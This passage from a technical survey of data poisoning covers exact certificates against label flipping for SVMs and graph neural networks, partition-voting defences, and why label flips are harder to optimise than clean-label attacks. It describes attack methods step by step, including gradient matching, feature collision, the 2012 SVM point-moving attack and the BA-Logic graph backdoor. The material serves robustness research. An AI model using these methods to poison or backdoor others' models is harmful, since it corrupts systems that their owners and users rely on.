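The method depends on a result that Yilan Chen and others proved in 2021. Suppose that a network trains on the hinge loss with a penalty on its last layer:

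$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - z_i f(x_i)\bigr) + \frac{1}{2C}\,\lVert w_{\text{last}} \rVert^2.$$

Multiplying this by $C$ gives the SVM's training objective, with the last layer's weights in place of $w$. The neural tangent kernel of a very wide network stays constant during training, so gradient descent leads to the same predictions as an SVM that uses this kernel. For a graph network, the kernel $k(x_i, x_j)$ already includes the effect of the links between nodes.

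The SVM in question has no offset $b$, so its decision function is $f_z(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i\, k(x_i, x)$. To certify the prediction for a test node $x_t$, Sabanayagam and colleagues look for the most damaging labels:

$$\min_{z} \;\; \operatorname{sign}\bigl(f_y(x_t)\bigr)\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i\, k(x_i, x_t) \qquad \text{with at most } L \text{ flips},$$

where the $\alpha_i$ come from training on $z$. If the minimum is above zero, no allowed set of flips changes the prediction. If it is below zero, the solution lists flips that do.

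### Replacing training with equations

This is still a bilevel problem, because every choice of $z$ requires training an SVM. But SVM training is convex, so a set of weights is optimal exactly when it satisfies certain conditions. For every training point, these are

$$z_i f_z(x_i) = 1 + u_i - v_i, \qquad u_i \alpha_i = 0, \qquad v_i (C - \alpha_i) = 0,$$

with $u_i$ and $v_i$ at least zero and $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Here $u_i$ measures how far the point lies beyond the margin, and $v_i$ is its hinge loss. As in any SVM, the last two conditions give points beyond the margin no weight and violators the full weight $C$. A program that searches for labels and weights satisfying these conditions never has to train anything.

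The conditions contain products of unknowns, which make such a search very hard. Sabanayagam and colleagues remove the products without approximating them. Since $z_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, they can replace $\alpha_i z_i$ with a new variable $g_i$ and require

$$-\alpha_i \le g_i \le \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i - C(1 - z_i) \le g_i \le C(1 + z_i) - \alpha_i.$$

If $C = 1$, $\alpha_i = 0.4$ and $z_i = -1$, the first pair of inequalities puts $g_i$ between −0.4 and 0.4, and the second puts it between −1.6 and −0.4. Only −0.4 satisfies both pairs, and it equals the product $\alpha_i z_i$. If $z_i = +1$ instead, the only possible value is 0.4.

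The expression $z_i f_z(x_i)$ contains a further product, $z_i g_j$, for every pair of training points. A variable $r_{ij}$ replaces each of these with similar inequalities:

$$-C(1 + z_i) \le r_{ij} + g_j \le C(1 + z_i), \qquad -C(1 - z_i) \le r_{ij} - g_j \le C(1 - z_i).$$

The products $u_i \alpha_i$ and $v_i(C - \alpha_i)$ must equal zero, so one factor in each has to be zero. A switch $s_i$, either 0 or 1, decides which:

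$$u_i \le s_i \Bigl( C \sum_{j} |k(x_i, x_j)| - 1 \Bigr), \qquad \alpha_i \le C(1 - s_i).$$

If the switch is on, the point has no weight and may lie beyond the margin. If it is off, $u_i$ is zero. The sum appears in the large brackets because no choice of labels can raise $f_z(x_i)$ above $C \sum_j |k(x_i, x_j)|$. A second switch does the same for $v_i$.

The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which is a linear programme where some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it exactly, though the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Each training label adds three of these, one for the label itself and two switches.

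### One prediction or a whole test set

Certifying each prediction separately assumes that the attacker can choose different flips for each one. In practice the victim trains the classifier once, so the same set of flips applies to every prediction. Suppose one flip can change the prediction for node P, another can change the prediction for node Q, and no single flip changes both. If the attacker can flip only one label, neither prediction can be certified, but at least one of them will always stay the same.

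A collective certificate gives the number of predictions that stay the same under the single set of label flips that changes the most predictions. To compute it, Sabanayagam and colleagues add a variable for each test node that is 1 if the node's prediction changes and 0 otherwise, then maximise the sum of these variables under the same constraints as before.

The two kinds of certificate can give very different results. In a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labels, an attacker with four flips could change any single prediction in every model tested. No one set of four flips changed all the predictions, and the models the paper compares on this point each kept more than 40 per cent of theirs. The ranking of models also differed. With two flips, APPNP was the most robust when the attacker could target each node separately, while SGC, the GCN without a ReLU, kept the most predictions under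 a single attack.

### What the exact certificate found

The experiments used two artificial graphs and two-class versions of several real ones, with ten labelled nodes per class. Each collective certificate on a real graph covered 50 random test nodes, and the researchers averaged the results over five random seeds. On the Karate Club graph, the method proves that the most damaging single flip cuts a GCN's accuracy by 50 per cent. SGC was much more robust on that graph.

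More labels do not guarantee safety. On the full Citeseer graph, with six classes and 20 labels in each, a GCN classified 66 per cent of the test nodes correctly. When the attacker could flip one of the 120 labels, choosing the label separately for each test node, certified accuracy was 10.7 per cent. The corresponding figures for SGC were 65.3 and 35.3 per cent.

No architecture was the most robust on every graph. With one flip on Citeseer's two largest classes, a GCN with skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers, provably kept 81 per cent of its predictions, compared with 66 per cent for an ordinary GCN. On Cora-ML it kept 84 per cent, slightly less than the ordinary GCN's 86. SGC did at least as well as the GCN in the average ranking on every data set, and extra layers usually reduced robustness. The certificate is exact for each trained model, but the ranking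 of architectures is only approximate, because it averages over five small samples and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds.

The most surprising result appears when the budget grows. This table gives the share of an ordinary GCN's predictions that provably survive a single attack on two-class graphs with 20 labels:

| Labels flipped | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
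|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 21.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

On Polblogs, the third through sixth flips gain the attacker almost nothing. The plateau is nearly the same on Cora-ML, but on Citeseer the share of predictions proven robust keeps falling. Sabanayagam and colleagues found some levelling-off on every data set, though not for every architecture, and did not determine its cause.

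One possible cause of the plateau is that a few flips are enough to push nearly every prediction into one class. Nodes that the clean model already assigned to that class do not change, and in a two-class graph they could easily make up 40 per cent or more of the test set. To change them too, the attacker has to reverse the predictions for both classes, which takes far more flips. Making an artificial graph denser also produced a plateau, which would fit this explanation because dense links tend to push all the predictions towards the same class. Checking whether the unchanged predictions all belong to one class would show whether the explanation is right.

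### Solving times and other limits

With 20 labels, certifying one prediction on Cora-ML or Citeseer took between a few seconds and a few minutes. A collective certificate on Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases. Certifying one prediction for the six classes of Citeseer took one to 30 minutes.

The exact method was too slow for the full Cora-ML graph, which has seven classes, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a shortcut. It finds the lowest score the attacker could give the predicted class and, separately, the highest score the attacker could give each other class. If the predicted class's lowest score is still above all the others, the prediction is safe. The shortcut can underestimate robustness, because the worst flips for one class may not be the worst for another. On Citeseer, where they could compare the two methods, the shortcut never fell more than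 one percentage point short of the exact answer. On Cora-ML, it took about 20 minutes per node, and in rare cases up to six hours.

The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Nobody has worked out the constant, so a developer cannot tell whether a particular network is wide enough. The certificate is therefore strong evidence about a real network's design, but it does not yet guarantee the trained model's robustness.

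SVMs have no such gap. The derivation uses only the kernel's values, so the same programme certifies an SVM with an RBF or linear kernel, the kind of model that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2011. Sabanayagam and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear kernel. The 2011 SVM also has an offset $b$, which would add the constraint $\sum_i g_i = 0$ and put a product $z_i b$ in each optimality condition. If $b$ is bounded, the same kind of inequalities could replace that product. An exact certificate would then give the number for which ALFA and correlated clusters can only give upper bounds, though only for training sets much smaller than the 500 points used in 2015.

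### Exact proofs for large data sets

The size of $C$ affects the solving time as well as the number of labels. The full Cora-ML graph was too slow partly because its models used a larger $C$ than those for Citeseer. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, show that the problem becomes easy when $C$ is small enough, namely when

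$$C \sum_{j} |k(x_i, x_j)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every training point } x_i.$$

No value of $f_z(x_i)$ can then exceed 1, so no point gets beyond the margin, whatever its label. Every point has the full weight $C$ before and after any flips, and retraining changes only the labels. The prediction is the sign of $\sum_i z_i\, k(x_i, x_t)$, which is much the same vote of the whole training set that the 2011 kernel correction gives in its most extreme setting.

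Sorting the training points by their contribution to the predicted class now gives the exact limit. If six points contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2, the total is 9. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the first lowers the total to 3 and flipping the second lowers it to −3. No single flip lowers the total by more than 6, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip. Lingam and colleagues' SGC attack sorts flips in the same way but applies the sort to a surrogate, whereas here the sort proves a limit for the victim itself.

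On CIFAR-10, this method certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's 1,000 voters cannot certify any against more than 500. The drawback is that a small $C$ limits how closely the classifier can follow the labels, which can lower accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive. The network in this test has one hidden layer without an activation function and works on features learnt in advance, so it amounts to an SVM with a linear kernel on those features.

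The same paper strengthens the guarantee for partition voting. Suppose ten voters split seven, two and one. The usual rule assumes that one flip can change a vote, so it certifies only two flips, because three changed votes could overturn the result. If an exact certificate shows that changing any one vote takes at least 40 flips, the attacker needs at least 120, and the ensemble withstands at least 119. In general, some votes take more flips to change than others, and the attacker looks for the combination that overturns the result with the fewest flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this combination can be found in time that grows only with the square of the number of voters.

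With this information, a few strong voters can be safer than many weak ones. For one type of voter on CIFAR-10, the median correct prediction withstood 219 flips with ten voters and 173 with 1,000. This comparison applies only to that type. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 flips with their own voters, on a slightly stricter measure.

### Partition voting on graphs

Few graphs have enough labels to divide among many voters. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 843 labels on Cora-ML into 80 groups, so each voter had about ten labels for seven classes. The vote was about 40 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

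To solve this, each voter generates extra labels. Label propagation first spreads the group's own labels through the graph, and the voter keeps the 50 most confident results in each class. A GNN trained on these then adds its own most confident predictions, and a final GNN is trained on all the labels. Each voter uses only its own group's labels, so a flip still affects at most one vote. Accuracy rose to around 80 per cent. The guarantee covers at most 40 flips, just under 5 per cent of the labels.

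The voters are finite networks of any design, so the guarantee does not depend on infinite width. The method runs on OGBN-ArXiv with 9,600 training labels, while Gosch and colleagues say the 2024 exact certificate can handle only 100 to 200 labels. The method relies on linked nodes usually having the same class, because otherwise the made-up labels are often wrong. It also needs far more labels than the 140 used in most earlier tests on Cora-ML. At ten labels per voter, 140 labels would allow only 14 voters, which could certify at most seven flips.

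## Why label flips are harder to optimise than clean-label attacks

Exact methods can find the worst label flips for at most a few hundred training points, unless the classifier has a special form. On larger data sets, attackers and researchers testing defences have to rely on heuristics. A clean-label attacker changes pixels instead of labels, and can use gradients to choose the changes because pixel values can be adjusted in small steps. This makes the search easier in practice, but nobody seems to have proved that label flipping is the harder problem for an ordinary SVM.

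### Too many sets, and flips that interact

When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to check how close ALFA comes to the best possible attack, they had to choose 20 of 300 labels to flip. There are over $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to do this, and training an SVM for each would take more than 200 trillion years at a billion SVMs a second. They stopped the search after a month on a 12-core workstation.

Choosing the best set of labels to flip is hard because the damage from one flip depends on which other labels the attacker flips. If every flip did a fixed amount of damage, the attacker could find the best 20 flips among 300 points by sorting the points by damage and taking the top 20. This would take a fraction of a second, even though there are $7 \times 10^{30}$ possible sets.

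A three-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the majority label of the three closest training points. Suppose all three are positive. Flipping one leaves the prediction unchanged, but flipping two reverses it. An attacker who flips each of 300 training labels separately and counts errors will see no change, and so has no reason to prefer the three that matter. Only 3 of the 44,850 possible pairs reverse the prediction. With eleven neighbours, all positive, the attacker needs six flips, and only 462 of about 963 billion sets of six work.

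The attacker can see the effect of a single flip by measuring the margin of the vote instead of the prediction. The margin falls from 3 to 1 after one flip and to −1 after two, so for a single input the attacker just flips the nearest neighbours. With many inputs, the total margin is a poor guide to how many predictions will reverse. For ten inputs that share no neighbours, flipping one neighbour of each lowers the margins by 20 in total and reverses no predictions. Flipping two neighbours of each of five inputs also lowers the margins by 20, but reverses five predictions.

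An SVM adds another interaction, because retraining on one false label can change how much damage the next one does.

### How clean-label attacks use gradients

A clean-label attacker can change each pixel only slightly, but many small changes can add up. For example, a feature might be a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increases the feature raises it by about 9. The gradient gives all 3,072 directions in one calculation. An attacker who flips labels would have to retrain the classifier to learn what each flip does.

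Goldblum and colleagues describe two main ways to use these gradients in a targeted attack. The older one, feature collision, assumes that the victim takes a public network that turns images into features and trains only a new last layer. The attacker wants a target image $x_t$ to end up in the wrong class, and starts from a training image $x_b$ that really belongs to that class. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image, the attacker solves

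$$\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the poisoned image onto the target in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the original. The last layer takes only features as input, so if it learns the poisoned image's correct label, it will tend to give the target the same label.

A refinement called Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with several poisoned images whose average features match the target's. In a 2020 benchmark, it beat the leading gradient-matching attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Feature collision was brittle in the same benchmark when the attacker didn't know the victim's network or training settings.

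Gradient matching also works when the victim trains the whole network from scratch. The attacker takes an already trained network with weights $\theta$ and computes the gradient that would teach it the wrong class $c$ for the target. The attacker then adjusts small changes $\delta_i$ to some training images so that ordinary training on them pushes the weights the same way:

$$\min_{\delta} \; 1 - \cos\Bigl( \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t, c), \; \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i) \Bigr),$$

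where $\ell$ is the training loss. If the two gradients are aligned, each step the victim takes to fit the poisoned images also makes the error on the target more likely. Witches' Brew, the 2020 attack that introduced this objective, was the first targeted poisoning attack to work on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet. FLIP also matches training steps, but it does so with soft labels that it must then round.

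### Backdoors with correct labels

Clean-label backdoors are harder to implant because the attacker adds the trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class. The model can learn the labels of those examples from their original content and ignore the trigger.

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how well attacks on graphs work without relabelling. The attacker links a trigger, which is a small group of extra nodes, to some training nodes and later to the nodes to be misclassified. Earlier attacks also relabelled the training nodes. Without relabelling, the best of them succeeded at most 71.7 per cent of the time across four data sets and three kinds of GNN. On PubMed, increasing the number of poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 raised the best success rate only from 71.1 to 71.5 per cent.

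Their own attack, BA-Logic, works in two stages:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and pick the nodes of the target class that it is least sure about. Their own features explain their labels poorly, which leaves more for the trigger to explain.
2. Train a small network to generate a trigger for each node. Its loss penalises any trigger whose influence on the prediction doesn't exceed that of the node's real neighbours by a set margin. Influence here is the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to a node's features.

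In BA-Logic, the attacker alternates between training a surrogate GCN for a few steps and updating the trigger generator. The attack succeeded between 94.9 and 100 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary nodes stayed within 1.4 percentage points of normal.

Even this attack includes some discrete choices. A link between two trigger nodes either exists or doesn't, so Zhang, Ma and Dai borrow a method for training networks with binary weights. They must also choose a set of nodes to poison, which they do by sorting.

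### From flipping labels to moving inputs, 2011 to 2012

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked SVMs both ways within about a year. Their 2011 attack builds sets of flips from random SVMs, retrains on each set, and keeps the most damaging. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), they instead add one point $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$ and move it through the input space:

1. Copy a training point and give the copy the opposite label.
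2. Retrain the SVM with the copy included.
3. Compute the gradient of the hinge loss on a validation set with respect to the copy's position.
4. Move the copy a small step in the direction that raises this loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.

For a validation point $x_k$, the gradient needs

$$\frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial x_c} = \alpha_c\, y_c\, \frac{\partial k(x_c, x_k)}{\partial x_c} + \sum_{j \in S} y_j\, k(x_j, x_k)\, \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c},$$

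where $S$ is again the set of margin points. ALFA-CR's formula for changing a label has the same three parts. The difference is that a slightly moved input is a legitimate training example, whereas a label of 0.9 is not.

They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images and a linear SVM. In the example runs they show, one added point raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The error after the first step comes from the false label alone, and moving the point raised it much further. Results varied a lot between random samples.

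The added point has a false label, so this isn't a clean-label attack. The validation loss isn't a convex function of the point's position, so the search finds only a local maximum. If the point starts too close to the class it is labelled as, it can end up beyond the margin with zero weight. The gradient then vanishes, as it does for such points in ALFA-CR.

### What rounding can lose

Most optimised label attacks get a gradient, or an easier problem, by pretending that a label can be partly flipped. They differ in what they allow to vary:

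| Attack | What varies continuously | Which labels the attacker flips | What rounding can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA | the share of a point's weight given to the false label | the $L$ highest shares | nothing, for a fixed classifier and equal costs |
| ALFA-CR | the label itself, for example from −1 to +1 | those that moved furthest | the effect of small changes to many labels |
| 2019 probabilistic solver, LafAK | the probability of a flip | the $L$ most probable | a partner that a flip needs to do damage |
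| FLIP | the probability of each class | those with the largest gap between a wrong class and the true one | small adjustments to all the other labels |

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how much a relaxed solution can lose when its fractions are rounded to whole flips. Suppose six inputs each have three neighbours of their own, all labelled positive, and the attacker has a budget of ten flips. A label flipped by a fraction $q$ contributes $1 - 2q$ to the vote. Setting $q = 0.51$ for all 18 neighbours uses only 9.2 flips and gives every input a score of −0.06, which reverses all six predictions. With whole flips, the attacker needs two per input and can reverse at most five. The relaxed solution doesn't show which ten labels to flip, because all 18 fractions are equal. An arbitrary choice could put three flips near each of two inputs and one near each of the other four, reversing only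 two predictions.

An attacker can avoid this by evaluating whole flips during the search. The meta attacks of Lingam and colleagues do so and use smooth probabilities only to compute the gradient, which is therefore approximate.

Clean-label attackers also have to round, because image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. But this changes a value by at most 0.5, or about 0.2% of its range, whereas rounding $q$ from 0.5 changes it by half its range.

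### Has anyone proved that label flipping is hard?

Clean-label poisoning is also a bilevel problem. The attacker picks the pixels and the victim then trains on them, and with a deep network neither the attacker's problem nor the victim's is convex. MetaPoison, which computes gradients through several steps of the victim's training, needs many graphics processors to run efficiently. Goldblum and colleagues say the bilevel problem takes a lot of computation even with gradient matching. The attacker also has to decide which images to alter, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov noted in 2012 that choosing the best starting points is a subset selection problem. But a poor starting set matters less than it does in label flipping, because the gradient can then improve each point.

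Papers on label flipping routinely call the search for the best flips NP-hard, but for SVMs the evidence is indirect. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert point out that even the simplest linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard and that integer programming is NP-hard in general. These results don't settle the question, because a hard class of problems can contain easy ones. Xiao and colleagues stated in 2015 that the SVM problem is NP-hard, but gave no proof. There seems to be no published proof for label flips against an SVM with its usual training objective.

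The closest result comes from Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They assume that the attacker knows the victim uses a linear classifier but not how the victim trains it. The attacker must find the fewest label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the tainted labels and gives a target input the class the attacker wants. They prove that this problem is NP-complete by converting a known hard problem into it, that of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge in a graph. Each node becomes a training point labelled −1, and each edge becomes a training point labelled +1. Giving the target the label −1 is meant to force the attacker to flip the label of at least one endpoint of every edge whose own label stays the same.

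As printed, the proof works only for classifiers without an offset $b$, although the paper allows one. With every weight equal to 1 and $b = -2$, a classifier fits all the training labels and labels the target −1, so the attacker needs no flips. This looks fixable by adding more all-zero points labelled +1 than the graph has nodes. Those points would force $b$ to be at least zero unless the attacker flipped all their labels, and the proof would then hold.

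Even with that repair, the theorem concerns whether a suitable classifier exists, and training may not find it. In one example, Gupta and colleagues found that changing two labels was enough for some linear classifier to output 4 for a handwritten 0. On this data set, their method chose an average of about 11 labels to flip per target. But when they flipped those labels and trained ordinary linear classifiers, the classifiers assigned the desired class to the targets only 17 per cent of the time.

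Attacks that don't flip labels can also be hard to optimise. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (2023) considers an attacker who changes individual entries in a data table to mislead a naive Bayes classifier. Finding the fewest changes that affect several test inputs at once is NP-complete, because a change made for one input may also affect others.

### When the best flips can be found

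Some label-flipping problems are easy to solve. For an SVM with a small $C$, Mohgaonkar and colleagues need only a sort, which takes time that grows only slightly faster than the number of training points. The same sort works for weighted nearest-neighbour classifiers and for kernel regression, which fits the labels with a squared loss, because the effects of the flips add up in these cases too. With more than two classes, the sort still finds the fewest flips that change the prediction at all. They describe finding the fewest flips that change it to a particular class as NP-hard, and compute upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide in their tests.

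For an ordinary SVM, Sabanayagam and colleagues' programme solves small cases exactly. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a similar reformulation for attackers who change a graph's node features. Changing features, unlike flipping labels, alters the kernel. The method only bounds these alterations, so its certificate isn't exact.

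When a problem is neither easy nor small, the minimum number of label flips can be very uncertain. Gupta and colleagues computed lower bounds on it by splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. For the digits 0 and 4, the average minimum per target was between 0.03 and 10.8 flips. For census data with 80,136 training points, it was between 87 and 2,542.

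The difficulty of finding the best attack doesn't make a classifier safe, since an attacker only needs one that is good enough. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) supports this by proving that, under certain conditions, polynomial-time poisoning attacks can greatly increase a small initial chance of error, such as one in a thousand. The theorem concerns poisoning in general and doesn't establish what an attacker can do by changing labels alone.

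### Harder to optimise, but often stronger

Flipping one label can do more damage than slightly altering one image. A flipped point counts towards the wrong class, possibly with the full weight $C$. A slightly altered image with a correct label still counts towards its own class, so the attacker has to find a change that causes an error elsewhere. The difference is clearest when the attacker wants to degrade the classifier on all inputs. One gradient-matching attack that Goldblum and colleagues describe does this by altering every image in the data set, whereas the best label-flipping attacks of 2015 brought SVMs close to 50 per cent error by flipping a fifth of the labels.

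A targeted attack can also succeed without optimisation, for example by relabelling every truck as a deer. An attacker who also controls the inputs can do more, as the 2012 attack shows.

Label flips are usually easier for a person to spot than small changes to pixels. If 1,500 of 50,000 labels are false, a reviewer who examines 100 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But one wrong label could be an honest mistake, and the reviewer may miss a very small attack. If only two of 1,404 labels are false, a random sample of 100 has about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

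Changing the inputs can also make a false label look more plausible. The 2012 attack gradually straightened a 7 labelled as a 1 until it resembled a 1. Clean-label attacks can leave traces too, since a backdoor on a graph adds nodes and links that an automatic check might find. BA-Logic makes its trigger nodes similar to the nodes they attach to, partly to avoid detection.

In practice, what an attacker has access to may matter more than how difficult or visible the attack is. In Zhang, Ma and Dai's example, Twitter keeps its labels for fake accounts on protected internal systems, but anyone can register new accounts and connect them to others. A crowd worker labelling images, by contrast, can choose the labels but cannot edit the images.
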